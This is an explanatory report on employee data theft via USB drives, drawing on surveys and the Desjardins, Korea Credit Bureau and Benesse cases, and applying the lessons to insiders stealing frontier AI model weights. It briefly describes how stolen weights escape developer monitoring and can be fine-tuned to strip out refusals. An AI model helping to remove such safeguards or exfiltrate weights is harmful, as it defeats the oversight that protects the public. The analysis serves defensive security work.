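# Employee Data Theft on USB Drives and the Risk of Insiders Stealing Frontier AI Model Weights

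## How data leaves on a USB drive, and what model weights are

Insider data theft is the taking of an organisation's information by someone it trusted with access. USB drives, which fit in a pocket and plug into almost any computer, have been a common tool for this for about two decades. Employees and contractors have used them to take customer records, source code and business plans. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) must now also protect the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and the accompanying code can run the model. Security specialists therefore worry that an employee could copy the weights, and earlier thefts may show what that employee would need.

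### The basic terms

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes vendors, custodians, repair staff and former employees. *Insider*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar definition and a narrower one, under which an insider is someone authorised to use a system who uses it in a way that those who granted the authorisation did not approve. The narrower definition is more useful for studying theft because the broad one covers nearly everyone on the payroll. In this report, an insider is therefore an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access that the organisation gave them.

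Exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation without permission. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats NIST's wording, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". An engineer who is allowed to read a design file at work can still exfiltrate it by taking a copy home.

Removable media are storage that people can unplug and carry away. NIST's *removable media device* lists flash drives, external hard drives, memory cards, optical discs and tapes. Organisations tolerate them because they are convenient. In Australia, the New South Wales Government's *Managing removable media records* describes them as cheap, easy to carry and quick at moving large amounts of data, but also lists their portability as a risk. Industrial sites may need them to update the built-in software of a machine on an isolated network or to copy its logs for diagnosis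 elsewhere, according to NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025).

An endpoint is a computer that a person works at, such as a laptop or workstation, as opposed to a server, which many people use over a network. Two kinds of software control copying from an endpoint to a USB drive. Device control restricts which devices people can plug in and whether they can write data to them. With Microsoft's version, a security team can block every USB drive, allow only particular ones, or allow only encrypted ones. Data loss prevention (DLP) checks the content of the file. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes it, following NIST, as strategies and programs that detect and prevent the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. DLP tools commonly monitor email and uploads as well as drives. If a company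 allows only its own encrypted drives, device control will let a salesperson copy the customer list on to one of them, but DLP may block the copy if it recognises the list as sensitive.

### Three kinds of insider

A careless insider can expose data by losing a USB drive. CISA classes this as negligence and says that negligent people generally know the security rules but choose to ignore them. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association, counts lost electronic media as an unintentional threat, in which the person meant no harm but made it substantially more likely. The organisation often cannot tell whether anyone found the drive or read it.

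Some departing employees take work to their next job. CISA mentions people who steal proprietary data "in the false hope of advancing their careers". Its definition of intellectual property theft applies even when the thief created what was taken, so it can cover code or a client list that a departing employee may well think of as their own.

The third kind steals for money, a cause or a state, often under the direction of someone outside. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre on catastrophic risks at the US research organisation RAND, described how such people are recruited in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. A competent recruiter usually starts with a story built around what the employee already believes, such as that AI should be free for everyone or that the company hides too much from the public, rather than with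 an offer of cash. The recruiter asks for small favours first and can later use them for blackmail. Some states threaten relatives, and a well-resourced state can train someone and send them to apply for a job. Nevo's examples come from espionage. One is Ana Montes, who openly objected to US policy in Central America while in a clerical job at the Department of Justice and later passed US intelligence to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. Nevo concedes that researchers know much less about this kind of recruitment than about hacking, so nobody can say how often it happens at technology companies.

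A safeguard that works against one of these people may not work against another. Encryption protects a lost drive from whoever finds it, but a departing employee who knows the password can open the files at home. Extra scrutiny of people who have resigned may catch that employee but miss one who was recruited to steal data and has no plans to leave.

### Four conditions for a theft by USB drive

Whoever the insider is, a theft by USB drive needs four things at once:

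1. The insider has permission to read the data.
2. A copy of the data is on a machine with a usable port, or within that machine's reach.
3. The drive is large enough.
4. The insider has a way out before anyone reacts.

Unlike hackers, insiders have permission to use the systems they steal from. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampering with AI models, observes that outside attackers have to get past a company's defences, while insiders start with valid credentials and know the systems. Some insiders have more access than others, though. A clerk who can look up one customer at a time is in a much weaker position to steal data than an analyst who can export the whole table.

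Device control works at the USB port. NIST also advises organisations to disable ports that nobody needs, either in software or physically, with port locks, epoxy or locked cabinets. These measures have to cover the machine that holds the data, and Microsoft's device control does not support servers, according to its documentation. Cutting a network off from the internet can leave people relying on USB ports to move data. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that USB sticks are the most common way to move data into and out of such isolated networks, and that an AI developer with one would need some way to bring in training data and take out finished models.

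The data that employees usually steal fits easily on a USB drive. A million customer records of a thousand characters each take up about one gigabyte, and a cheap USB stick can hold many times that. A thief can also take only part of the data, since half a customer list is still useful.

An insider has to finish copying the data and leave the building, or the company, before somebody notices and acts. Larger amounts of data take longer to copy, which gives the defender more time. NIST recommends alerts when a person inserts a drive and when data moves to it, and logs that record the user, the drive's serial number and the time. A guard or analyst who sees an alert at once can stop a theft, while a log that nobody reads for a month can only help to identify the thief afterwards.

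Removing any one of the four conditions prevents theft by USB drive, but the same person may still be able to take the data through email or a cloud account.

### What model weights are

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the numbers parameters, a term that covers weights and another set of values called biases. People in the field usually call all of them "weights". They are stored on disk as long tables of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

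Those tables are valuable because they are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights that drew on interviews with 32 experts, describes them as the culmination of costly computing power, training data and improvements in training methods. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Reproducing the weights takes all of these, but someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That price doesn't include the servers full of AI chips that a large model needs. A rival company or a state can get such servers much more easily than a lone employee can, so a thief without a buyer or a sponsor may have little use for the weights.

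Someone with stolen weights can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company can monitor what customers do with a model on its own servers and refuse dangerous requests. According to Nevo, whoever holds stolen weights escapes that monitoring and can train the model a little further to remove the refusals the developer built into it.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a stolen model may keep its value after a newer one comes out, depending on what the thief wants it for. Newer models do erode a competitor's gain, though a theft might still put that competitor years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Someone who wants to use a dangerous capability to do harm can still use the stolen model just as well after a better one exists elsewhere. These considerations do not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

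### Where the weights are kept

The weights of a leading model are normally stored on servers in data centres, the large buildings of networked computers where companies train and run their models. An employee can use the model from a laptop without the weights being copied to it, because the laptop only sends a question over the network and receives the text that a server generates. At the second of its five security levels, RAND recommends storing weights only on servers and never on local devices.

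RAND lists five settings in which model weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, the service for outside customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each may involve further copies, and RAND warns that one poorly guarded copy can undo the protection of all the others. Most of these uses, however, do not require a person to have free access to the weights. A researcher can often work through software that runs the model but provides no way to copy it.

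### Why people compare the two thefts

RAND's experts disagreed about many threats, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk to model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, also places insiders among the most significant risks. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers saw an alleged recording attempt as a reason for AI companies to restrict what their employees can access.

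People tend to form one of two opposite impressions of how easy model weights are to steal. One is that a model is a file, and files are easy to carry. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and that one file holds the value of years of work. Gekker and colleagues come close to this view when they write that one compromised insider "could exfiltrate years of research in minutes". They are arguing for stricter background checks and give no measurement to support "minutes". Their claim is easy to believe for design documents, but for weights it depends on how much data there is and how fast it can move.

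RAND expected leading models to take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), which it thought would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise notes that their volume makes weights harder to steal than individual customer data, and assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If that is right, half a model would be of little use to a thief, unlike half a customer list. But the paper is about an attacker who has to send the weights out over a network. It expressly excludes the physical insider, who could copy them to a USB drive, so its point about volume does not necessarily apply there.

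Nevo used a calculation to examine the idea that weights are "closely held". Suppose a company gives 50 people full permission to read the weights, and its chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of them is honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that somebody leaks is nearly two in three. The 98 per cent is illustrative, not measured, but the calculation shows how quickly small doubts add up. Some of the experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that the number of people with access must fall drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Even with 20 people, the chance of a leak is about one in three. The calculation covers only permission and the will to abuse it, however, and a dishonest employee would still need a usable port, a large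 enough drive and time to get away.

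## What surveys found employees carrying on USB drives

By the mid-2000s, ordinary office workers had usable USB ports and drives large enough for most files, and companies that sold drives or security software began paying for surveys of what people copied. M-Systems (2005), a developer of USB flash drives, commissioned an early survey, in which 64 per cent of respondents who used a drive for work said they used it to move files between work and home. Most of them presumably meant no harm, but a log would record their copying and a thief's in the same way.

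### Personal drives at work in 2008

SanDisk, another maker of flash drives, commissioned a survey that measured the kinds of files involved. In March 2008 the research firm Applied Research-West telephoned US employees who used computers at work and, separately, corporate IT managers. According to StorageNewsletter's *77% of Corporate End Users Have Used Flash Drives for Work-Related Purposes*, 77 per cent of the employees had used a personal flash drive for work. The IT managers estimated that 35 per cent had.

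Part of that gap may come from the wording, since employees said whether they had ever used such a drive, while managers estimated how many people use one. The gap still suggests that many IT departments had little idea how many personal drives their colleagues were plugging in. SanDisk's announcement gives no sample size for either group, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

Many of these employees were not breaking any rule they knew of. Forty-four per cent said that, as far as they knew, their organisation did not forbid copying company data to a personal drive, and another 16 per cent were not aware of any policy. The remaining 40 per cent said their company forbade it. Since 77 per cent had used a personal drive for work and 40 per cent reported a ban, at least 17 per cent must have been in both groups. Some of them may have used the drive before the ban, or carried nothing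 that it covered.

The survey also listed the files most likely to end up on a personal drive: customer records (25 per cent), financial information (17 per cent), business plans (15 per cent), employee records and marketing plans (13 per cent each), and intellectual property and source code (6 per cent each). Each person seems to have named only one kind of file, so the first figure probably doesn't mean that a quarter of employees carried customer records. The announcement's wording is "most likely to be copied", and the seven shares add up to 95 per cent, which would fit if a few people named something else. If people had ticked everything they had ever copied, the total would probably have been well over 100 per cent.

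The percentages therefore describe the mix of files on the drives, not the proportion of employees who took each kind. A programmer who copied source code every week, but customer records more often, would count only towards customer records. Estimating the rate of theft for one kind of file would also require knowing how many employees copied anything without permission and how many had access to that kind. Source code probably ranks low partly because most office workers have none to copy.

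SanDisk had a commercial reason to publicise the danger, since it announced a new version of its software for managing secure flash drives alongside the results (Dark Reading, *SanDisk Reveals Flash Drive Threat, Offers Solution*, 2008). Much of the danger it described came from lost drives. Twelve per cent of the employees had found a flash drive in a public place, and 55 per cent put looking at the contents among the three things they would most likely do with one. Someone who takes a customer list home to work on can expose it by losing the drive, without stealing anything.

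### What people kept when they left a job

Surveys of people who have recently left a company come closer to measuring theft. The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, ran one on the web in January 2009 for Symantec, which sold DLP software. Its report, *Data Loss Risks During Downsizing* (2009), covers 945 US adults who had lost or changed a job in the previous 12 months, had a work computer, and had needed confidential information for their work. Of these, 553 (59 per cent) said they had kept some company data.

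The researchers asked those 553 how they had taken it and let them choose more than one method. Sixty-one per cent had taken paper, 53 per cent had copied files to a CD or DVD, 42 per cent had used a USB stick, and 38 per cent had sent attachments to a personal email account. Another 35 per cent had not deleted files that were already on a home computer. The answers add up to 273 per cent, or nearly three methods per person, so many of these people would still have had another way to take data if their company had blocked its USB ports.

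Ponemon found that 59 per cent of the people who left kept some data, and 42 per cent of those took data on a USB stick. That is about 25 per cent of all the people who left. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for each row.

| Kind of data | StorageNewsletter: most likely to be copied to a personal drive | Ponemon Institute: share of the people who kept data | Ponemon Institute: share of everyone who left |
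|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 25% | 39% | 23% |
| Employee records | 13% | 35% | 20% |
| Financial information | 17% | 16% | 9% |
| Source code | 6% | 3% | 2% |

The 3 per cent who kept source code were about 17 people. This low share doesn't show that programmers are unusually honest, because only 1 per cent of the sample had worked in research and development, against 24 per cent in sales. About a fifth had worked in corporate IT, but the study does not record how many of them had access to any code.

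The Ponemon Institute called all of this stealing, which is too strong for some of it. The institute asked whether people had kept "any company data or information". Of those who had kept something, 41 per cent listed digital photos. Sixteen per cent said they had permission, although few of them had it from a supervisor and more than half had inferred it from seeing other laid-off colleagues keep things. But 79 per cent, nearly half of everyone who left, admitted they had no permission. Among the people without clear permission, 54 per cent said that everyone else did it, 53 per cent that the information might be useful later and 52 per cent that they had helped to create it. Only 13 per cent said it was an accident. Among those who kept data and found a new job, 67 per cent said they had used the data to get it.

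About 81 per cent of people with an unfavourable view of their former employer took data, compared with about 24 per cent of those with a favourable view. These rates are calculated from the study's chart and appendix. The chart shows that, of the people who took data, 61 per cent had an unfavourable view, 13 per cent had a favourable one and 26 per cent were unsure, and the appendix gives the total number of people holding each view. The study's text instead gives 61 per cent as the share of people with an unfavourable view who took data, and 26 per cent as the share of those with a favourable view. Redmond Channel Partner's *New Study Highlights Data Losses from Employee Turnover* repeated both figures. People gave their opinion of the employer after they had left, so some may have formed it to justify taking the data.

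The 945 people make up 0.27 per cent of the 351,563 on the original list. Most of the others never received the invitation or never replied. About 26,000 people (7 per cent) replied, and the screening questions removed some 24,000 of them, mostly because they had not changed jobs. Because the response rate was so low, people with a grievance may have been over-represented.

Later Ponemon studies found similar habits. *Recent Study Reveals Troubling Amount of Employee Misuse and Theft*, a summary of one of them by the law firm Littler, describes a survey of 3,317 people in six countries. Half admitted leaving a job with some of their employer's confidential information, and 40 per cent said they would use it in their next job. The most common excuse for misusing data was that it did not hurt the company.

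Ponemon Institute surveyed 2,942 IT staff in ten countries for *The State of USB Drive Security in Europe* (2011). Sixty-two per cent were certain, or thought it most likely, that a missing USB drive had caused a data breach at their organisation in the previous two years. On average, they blamed employees' negligence rather than fraud or theft for 64 per cent of missing drives. Many respondents must have been guessing what the missing drives held, because only 29 per cent agreed that their organisation had the technology to prevent or quickly detect an unauthorised download to a drive.

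Kingston Technology, which sells USB drives, sponsored the European survey, and like SanDisk and Symantec it stood to gain from alarming results. Self-reporting probably lowered the figures, because people who have stolen something have a reason to hide it even in a confidential survey. Nobody has measured how much sponsorship or self-reporting affected the results. The surveys are good evidence that copying was common in those years, but their exact percentages deserve little weight.

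### Removable media and cloud uploads since 2022

Newer figures often come from software that logs what employees do with files, so they do not depend on employees' memory or honesty. Cyberhaven, which sells such software, analysed the behaviour of 1.4 million employees for its *2022 Insider Risk Report* (2022) and found that 9 per cent had taken or exposed sensitive data in the first half of that year. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported from the same research that cloud storage accounts made up 27.5 per cent of incidents, personal webmail about 19 per cent and removable drives one in seven.

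The average was 0.045 incidents per employee per month. A company of 1,000 people would log about 45 incidents a month, most of them accidents and about six involving a removable drive. Incidents rose by 83 per cent in the two weeks before an employee resigned. A company that starts watching people only after they give notice would miss that period.

Cyberhaven's *Insider Risk Report Q1 2024* (2024) draws on 831,000 incidents between November 2023 and January 2024. Removable media still accounted for 15.6 per cent of them, slightly more than in the earlier report, compared with 22.7 per cent for personal cloud storage and 13.1 per cent for generative AI tools. These figures cover only companies that bought Cyberhaven's product, and its customers may have changed between the two reports, so the small rise means little.

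IBM's 2026 study covers more serious events, data breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Attackers copied data to removable media in nearly 10 per cent of the breaches, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Malware scans and checks on incoming traffic don't detect this copying, so those breaches took an average of 258 days to identify and contain, 11 days above the overall mean and longer than any other kind. The 10 per cent figure does not separate insiders from outsiders who got hold of a machine, so employees' share could be much smaller.

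Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly analysis of breaches reported by many organisations, attributes 766 of 22,624 breaches, or about 3.4 per cent, to people misusing access they legitimately had. Their most common motive was convenience, at 60 per cent, followed by money at 33 per cent and espionage at 4 per cent. Verizon's typical case of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home, much as the drive owners of 2005 were doing with USB drives. A 2026 Ponemon study of 354 organisations for the security company DTEX found that negligence and mistakes cost the average organisation $10.3 million a year, compared with $4.7 million for malicious insiders, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reported.

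Source code is much more prominent in the recent data than it was in 2008. Cyberhaven's *10 most common forms of company data employees steal or expose* (2022) lists it directly after customer data. In Verizon's DLP records, it was by a large margin the most common type of data that employees sent to outside AI tools without authorisation. This may be because many programmers now use AI tools to write code and can quickly paste some in, rather than because they have become less careful. The mix of data that leaves a company depends heavily on which route is counted and whose computers the software monitors.

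### From office files to model weights

These figures all describe copying that was easy and mostly seemed harmless to the person doing it. The files were on the employee's own computer or a few clicks away, few companies checked, and people told themselves that the data was partly theirs or that the company would not miss it. An AI researcher could think the same way about code or notes they had written, but would find it much harder to think that way about the weights of an unreleased model, which are costly to train and normally stay on servers. The 59 per cent figure from 2009 and the 9 per cent figure from 2022 therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people at an AI company would take the weights.

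The managers' guess of 35 per cent is more relevant. If an AI company's security staff were equally wrong about where employees keep copies, the company could believe its weights were only on servers when some copies were elsewhere.

The closest figure for deliberate theft is Verizon's 4 per cent for espionage. If that share holds for all 766 misuse breaches, it comes to about 30 cases among more than 22,000 breaches. The true number could be higher, because undetected spies don't appear in breach databases and are unlikely to confess in a survey.

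Even if every respondent answered honestly, the surveys would be too small to measure something as rare as the theft of a closely guarded asset. If none of 945 people had stolen one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. (When a sample contains no cases, statisticians usually take three divided by the sample size as the upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence.) In Nevo's example, 50 people have full access to the weights. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of them is a thief.

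## Customer records taken by staff and contractors

Customer records were the most common files in the 2008 survey of personal drives, though most of that copying was on a small scale. In the following decade, insiders in Canada, South Korea and Japan took millions of customer records, and regulators, courts and an investigating committee later established how they did it.

### Desjardins

In May 2019, Desjardins, a cooperative financial group in Quebec, reported a theft of customer data that affected close to 9.7 million people. *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada following an investigation* (Therrien, 2020) called it the largest breach ever in Canada's financial services sector. The data included names, dates of birth, social insurance numbers, addresses and transaction histories. The total covers everyone whose data the employee responsible could access, so he may have taken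 fewer people's records.

The employee worked in the marketing department. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Desjardins’ compliance with PIPEDA following a breach of personal information* (2020), Desjardins kept the records in two data warehouses, large databases that gather information from other systems for analysis. One held credit data and the other banking data. The employee could use the banking warehouse but did not have permission to see the personal information in it.

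Some of his colleagues did have permission. In September 2017 and November 2018, in the course of their work, they copied confidential banking data to folders on the department's shared drive that everyone in marketing could open. They should have used the drive's restricted folder for such files. From January 2016 to June 2018, one or more employees also copied personal information from the credit warehouse to the same drive every month. Between March 2017 and May 2019, he moved these files from the shared drive to his work computer and copied them to USB drives, so he never had to break into the banking warehouse.

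Desjardins had many of the usual safeguards, at least on paper. It had checked the employee's background before hiring him and found nothing of concern. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and, every year, a statement about the code of conduct. Desjardins described him as a skilled employee whom many colleagues relied on. A company directive prohibited storing personal information on devices that Desjardins did not own, but the company's computers still accepted personal USB drives. An internal study had already found a high risk of data loss through USB drives and recommended monitoring. Desjardins was still installing a system to block personal drives when it learned of the theft. Its DLP tools monitored email from 2018 but did not filter web traffic until 2019, and its staff analysed event logs only after someone reported an incident.

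Nobody at Desjardins noticed the copying, which lasted at least 26 months. Police in Laval, a city next to Montreal, found evidence of it during a separate investigation and told the company.

The buyers seem to have been lenders and fraudsters. According to media reports cited by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the employee was suspected of selling data to a private lender, and some of it then reached a second lender and his partner, an investment and insurance adviser. The adviser allegedly admitted paying C$40,000 for lists of Desjardins members. Global News' *Alleged mastermind in major data theft, fraud at Desjardins among 5 arrested* (2024) reported that, according to police, three other suspects had used the data for fraud worth C$8.9 million between September 2018 and January 2019.

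According to a police search warrant application, cited in a news report that Dissent (2022) quoted in *Data theft at Desjardins*, the employee offered to name the company that had bought the data in return for unemployment benefit, no criminal charges and no media coverage. Police arrested him and four others in June 2024, five years after Desjardins disclosed the theft. The charges in the case include fraud, identity theft and trafficking in identity information. Spanish police arrested an alleged buyer in November 2025 (Global News, *Canadian fugitive arrested in Spain over major Desjardins data leak*, 2026), and Mexican authorities arrested the last wanted suspect in July 2026.

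The privacy commissioner's office found that Desjardins had broken federal privacy rules on safeguards, accountability and data retention. The employee had accessed 3.9 million inactive files, some of them inactive for decades, which could not have leaked if Desjardins had deleted them. The office did not impose a fine, and Desjardins accepted its recommendations. Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, issued its own order against the company in *Décision n° 2020-PDG-0074* (2020). Desjardins puts the maximum payout under its class-action settlement at $200,852,500, or about $21 for each of the 9.7 million people.

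### Korea Credit Bureau

The Desjardins employee relied on his colleagues' copies, but three companies in South Korea gave an outside contractor direct access to their records. Korea Credit Bureau (KCB), which collects consumer credit information, had put an employee named Park in charge of its fraud detection system. In 2012 and 2013 it sent him to KB Kookmin Card, NongHyup Card and Lotte Card to help develop similar systems. During this work, he copied customer records to a USB drive and passed 104 million of them to an outside company, according to Asia Economy's *'Nonghyup Card Data Leak' Concludes After 10 Years*.

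That figure must count records rather than people, since South Korea had only about 50 million inhabitants. Asia Economy's *Personal Information Leak... Court Orders KCB to Compensate KB Kookmin Card* gives 53.78 million affected customers for KB Kookmin and 25.11 million for NongHyup. Former customers and duplicate entries may explain some of the excess. *S. Korean credit card firms punished for data leak* (2014) reports that the leak affected more than 20 million people, or over 40 per cent of the population. The records included names, mobile phone numbers and resident registration numbers, which in most cases identify a person for life.

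The public learned of the theft from prosecutors in January 2014, more than a year after the copying began. For days, thousands of customers crowded into branches to cancel or replace their cards. Regulators then banned the three companies from issuing new cards for three months. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote that the ban also covered cash advances, loans and joint marketing, and that the companies had to handle card withdrawals and replacements for more than seven million accounts. Senior managers at all three companies resigned.

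Park went to prison. The courts also convicted the card companies of negligence for letting a contractor freely extract customer information. The fines were small, at 15 million won (about US$13,000) each for KB Kookmin and NongHyup and 10 million won for Lotte. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the fines, as Asia Economy's *'Mass Customer Data Leak'... Fines Confirmed for Three Card Companies* reported.

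KCB denied responsibility for what its employee had done on other companies' premises, but a Seoul court ordered it to pay 40.4 billion won to KB Kookmin and 18 billion won to NongHyup. After further litigation, the amount KCB owed NongHyup came to 28.3 billion won, nearly 1,900 times NongHyup's own fine. The courts thus held both the companies that had given Park access and the company that employed him responsible. Customers who joined a lawsuit received 100,000 won each, according to Asia Economy's *Could It Be My Information Too?*.

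### Benesse

A contractor took the details of about 48.58 million people from Benesse, a Japanese company that sells correspondence courses for children, in a case that came to light in 2014. Most of what is known about how he did it comes from Benesse Holdings' *個人情報漏えい事故調査委員会による調査結果のお知らせ* (2014), a summary of an investigating committee's findings. An outside lawyer led the committee, but one of its five members was Benesse's vice-president, and Benesse wrote the summary. It is nevertheless frank about the company's failures.

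The contractor was a 39-year-old systems engineer who worked at Synform, the Benesse subsidiary that ran the customer database. He was employed by a firm further down a chain of subcontractors, according to Monolith Law Office's *Corporate Personal Information Leaks and the Risk of Damage Compensation*. The committee found that Synform sometimes gave contractors broad access to personal data without knowing which firm in the chain employed them.

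The database was in a secure data centre, with a private line to Synform's offices. Cables locked the contractors' computers in place, cameras covered the entrances, and contractors had to pass a security test before starting work. Filters blocked online storage sites. The engineer extracted customer records from the database, saved them on his work computer and copied them to his own phone over a USB cable. Synform used device control software to stop people from writing data to external devices, but after an upgrade it no longer covered some kinds of device, including his phone, and he had learned of this gap.

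Two other safeguards should have drawn attention to him. One system emailed a manager when an unusually large amount of data moved between a server and someone's computer, but nobody had set it up for this database, partly because Synform had never clearly defined which servers it should cover. Logs also recorded every connection to the database. They helped investigators afterwards, but nobody had been checking them regularly for signs of theft. According to the committee, most people at Benesse and its subsidiaries probably believed that no insider would deliberately take a large amount of customer data.

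The engineer was downloading records by the end of 2013, and at least one data broker had them by January 2014. Benesse suspected nothing until 27 June, when enquiries from customers suggested that their details had leaked. Police arrested the engineer on 17 July, and a court later sent him to prison.

The estimated size of the theft kept changing. Benesse first announced 7.6 million records and raised the figure to about 22.6 million on 21 July, according to a summary by Japan's economy ministry (METI), *ベネッセ情報漏えい事案の概要と経済産業省の対応について* (2014). Police then gave Benesse the data that the engineer had sold, which contained about 216.39 million entries. Removing exact duplicates left 69.84 million. Benesse then matched names, birth dates and phone numbers to find entries for the same person, which reduced the total to 35.04 million. Some of these entries covered more than one person, so the number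 of people came to 48.58 million.

The engineer sold the data to three brokers who trade in lists of names, and through them it reached other businesses. Japanese media put his earnings at about 2.5 million yen (US$24,600), according to *Tokyo police make arrest in massive data leak case* (2014). At that figure, he earned about one yen for every 19 people in the data. As of August 2014, the ministry had no confirmation that card or bank details had leaked and no reports of financial losses. In a February 2023 judgment published by the Courts of Japan (2023), a court ordered Benesse and Synform to pay each successful plaintiff 3,300 yen, about 64,000 times the engineer's reported earnings per person, plus interest.

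### Contractors and late discovery

A later Japanese case lasted much longer. In October 2023 the telephone company NTT West disclosed that a temporary worker at one of its subsidiaries had been taking customer data for about ten years. The worker, who helped run systems for call centres, copied millions of records to USB drives.

All four people worked inside the organisations whose data they took, three of them as contractors or temporary staff. This doesn't show that contractors are less honest than employees. Companies often hire outside firms to build and maintain databases, which gives contractors access to the data, and nobody has counted the contractors who had the same access and took nothing. But contractors are harder to supervise. The company that owns the data may know little about them, and their employer may not see what they do all day. In *ベネッセ顧客情報漏えい事件の事例研究*, a case study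 of the Benesse theft, Higuchi (樋口) argues that a company can lose its sense of responsibility for work it has outsourced. The failures Higuchi lists include unchecked logs and the freedom to bring personal devices into the office.

In response, Benesse decided to end contractors' access to personal data. That would have stopped this engineer, but the Desjardins case shows that permanent employees can steal data too. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered Desjardins' background checks acceptable, yet they found nothing on the employee responsible, possibly because there was nothing to find when Desjardins hired him.

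In the three main cases, the theft became known through police, prosecutors or customers. The Laval police and the Benesse customers came across the stolen data only after it had left the company. A company that doesn't monitor copying has to wait until somebody uses the data. But companies may notice theft more often than these cases suggest, because stopping someone at the door with a USB drive probably won't lead to a public inquiry. Public cases also leave out thefts that nobody ever discovers.

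Theft of model weights could take longer to discover than theft of customer data. Companies tend to learn that customer data was stolen because buyers use it to contact or defraud customers. A state that obtained a model's weights could run the model on its own servers without contacting anyone, so the developer might never receive a warning from outside.

### The problem of secondary copies

A secondary copy is a copy of data outside the system an organisation built to protect it. Such copies are a problem because permission to read data usually depends on where it is stored. When an authorised person copies a file from a restricted database to a shared folder, anyone who can open the folder can read the file. The database's logs may record the copying, but not who later opens the file in the folder.

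At Desjardins, a copy on a shared drive gave the employee permission to read the data, the first of the four conditions for a theft by USB drive. He did not have permission to read the confidential part of the banking warehouse, where the data was kept. At Benesse, the engineer already had permission, and a secondary copy met the second condition by putting the data within reach of a USB port. Locks and cameras protected the original database in a data centre, where he could not plug anything in. They did not protect the copy, which he could reach from his work computer, and that computer had a USB port.

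People usually make secondary copies to save time, and the privacy commissioner's office counts this as a distinct type of insider threat. Its example is an employee who means no harm but knowingly breaks a rule by putting personal information in an open folder to work faster. The marketing staff who filled the shared drive fit that description. A written rule gives little protection when breaking it makes everyone's work easier and nobody checks. Several employees knew about the monthly copying from the credit warehouse, and it continued for two and a half years.

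One remedy is to make the copies less valuable. Desjardins' standards required staff to remove or mask secret data before moving it out of its protected environment. Masking replaces real details with harmless substitutes, such as a made-up social insurance number. It works well when people need to study patterns rather than contact customers. The Benesse committee criticized the company's customer database for holding more identifiable personal information than staff needed for marketing analysis, its main use. Benesse began planning to remove all personal data from its analysis systems.

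Companies can also let people work on the data without giving them a copy. Synform replaced its contractors' computers with thin clients, which cannot save data locally and display programs and files that stay on a server. Desjardins built a restricted environment for analysing large amounts of confidential data, with controls on what staff could take out. It also bought a tool that searches shared folders for misplaced confidential files. Such a tool is useful because a new system does not remove copies that people made earlier.

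An AI company could face the same problem if a researcher copied model weights somewhere convenient for an experiment and left them there, so rules on copies matter as much as protecting the original. The problem may be easier to fix for weights, because few people at an AI company need them as a file, while a marketing department has many ordinary reasons to export a customer list.

### Why customer data suits this kind of theft

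Customer data takes up little space. At a thousand characters per record, data on the 9.7 million people in the Desjardins case would fill about 10 gigabytes, and the 104 million Korean records would fill about 100 gigabytes. Drives that could hold either set were on sale at the time. Spread evenly over 26 months, the Desjardins data would come to about 12 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a few photographs. The copying was probably much less regular, but a thief who works slowly can move very little on any one day. An alert triggered only by unusually large transfers could easily miss it.

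A thief can also sell customer data in parts. If buyers pay a fixed price per name, a tenth of the list sells for a tenth of the price. One suspect in the Desjardins case had a list of 1.6 million people, about a sixth of the total, according to Global News. A fraudster can impersonate someone on that list without having the other 8.1 million names. A company that interrupts the copying halfway therefore prevents only about half of the harm.

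The same list can be sold more than once, because the seller can keep a copy. Quebec police described suspects who traded lists among themselves and sold them to others who ran separate frauds. In the Benesse case, the engineer sold data with about three times as many total entries as distinct ones. He may have sold much the same list to each of the three brokers, although duplicates within a single list could also explain the ratio.

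Buyers can open a list of names on an ordinary computer and start calling people the same day. Some of the information also stays accurate for decades, because a date of birth doesn't change and people rarely get a new social insurance number. That is why the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described the risk of identity theft as enduring.

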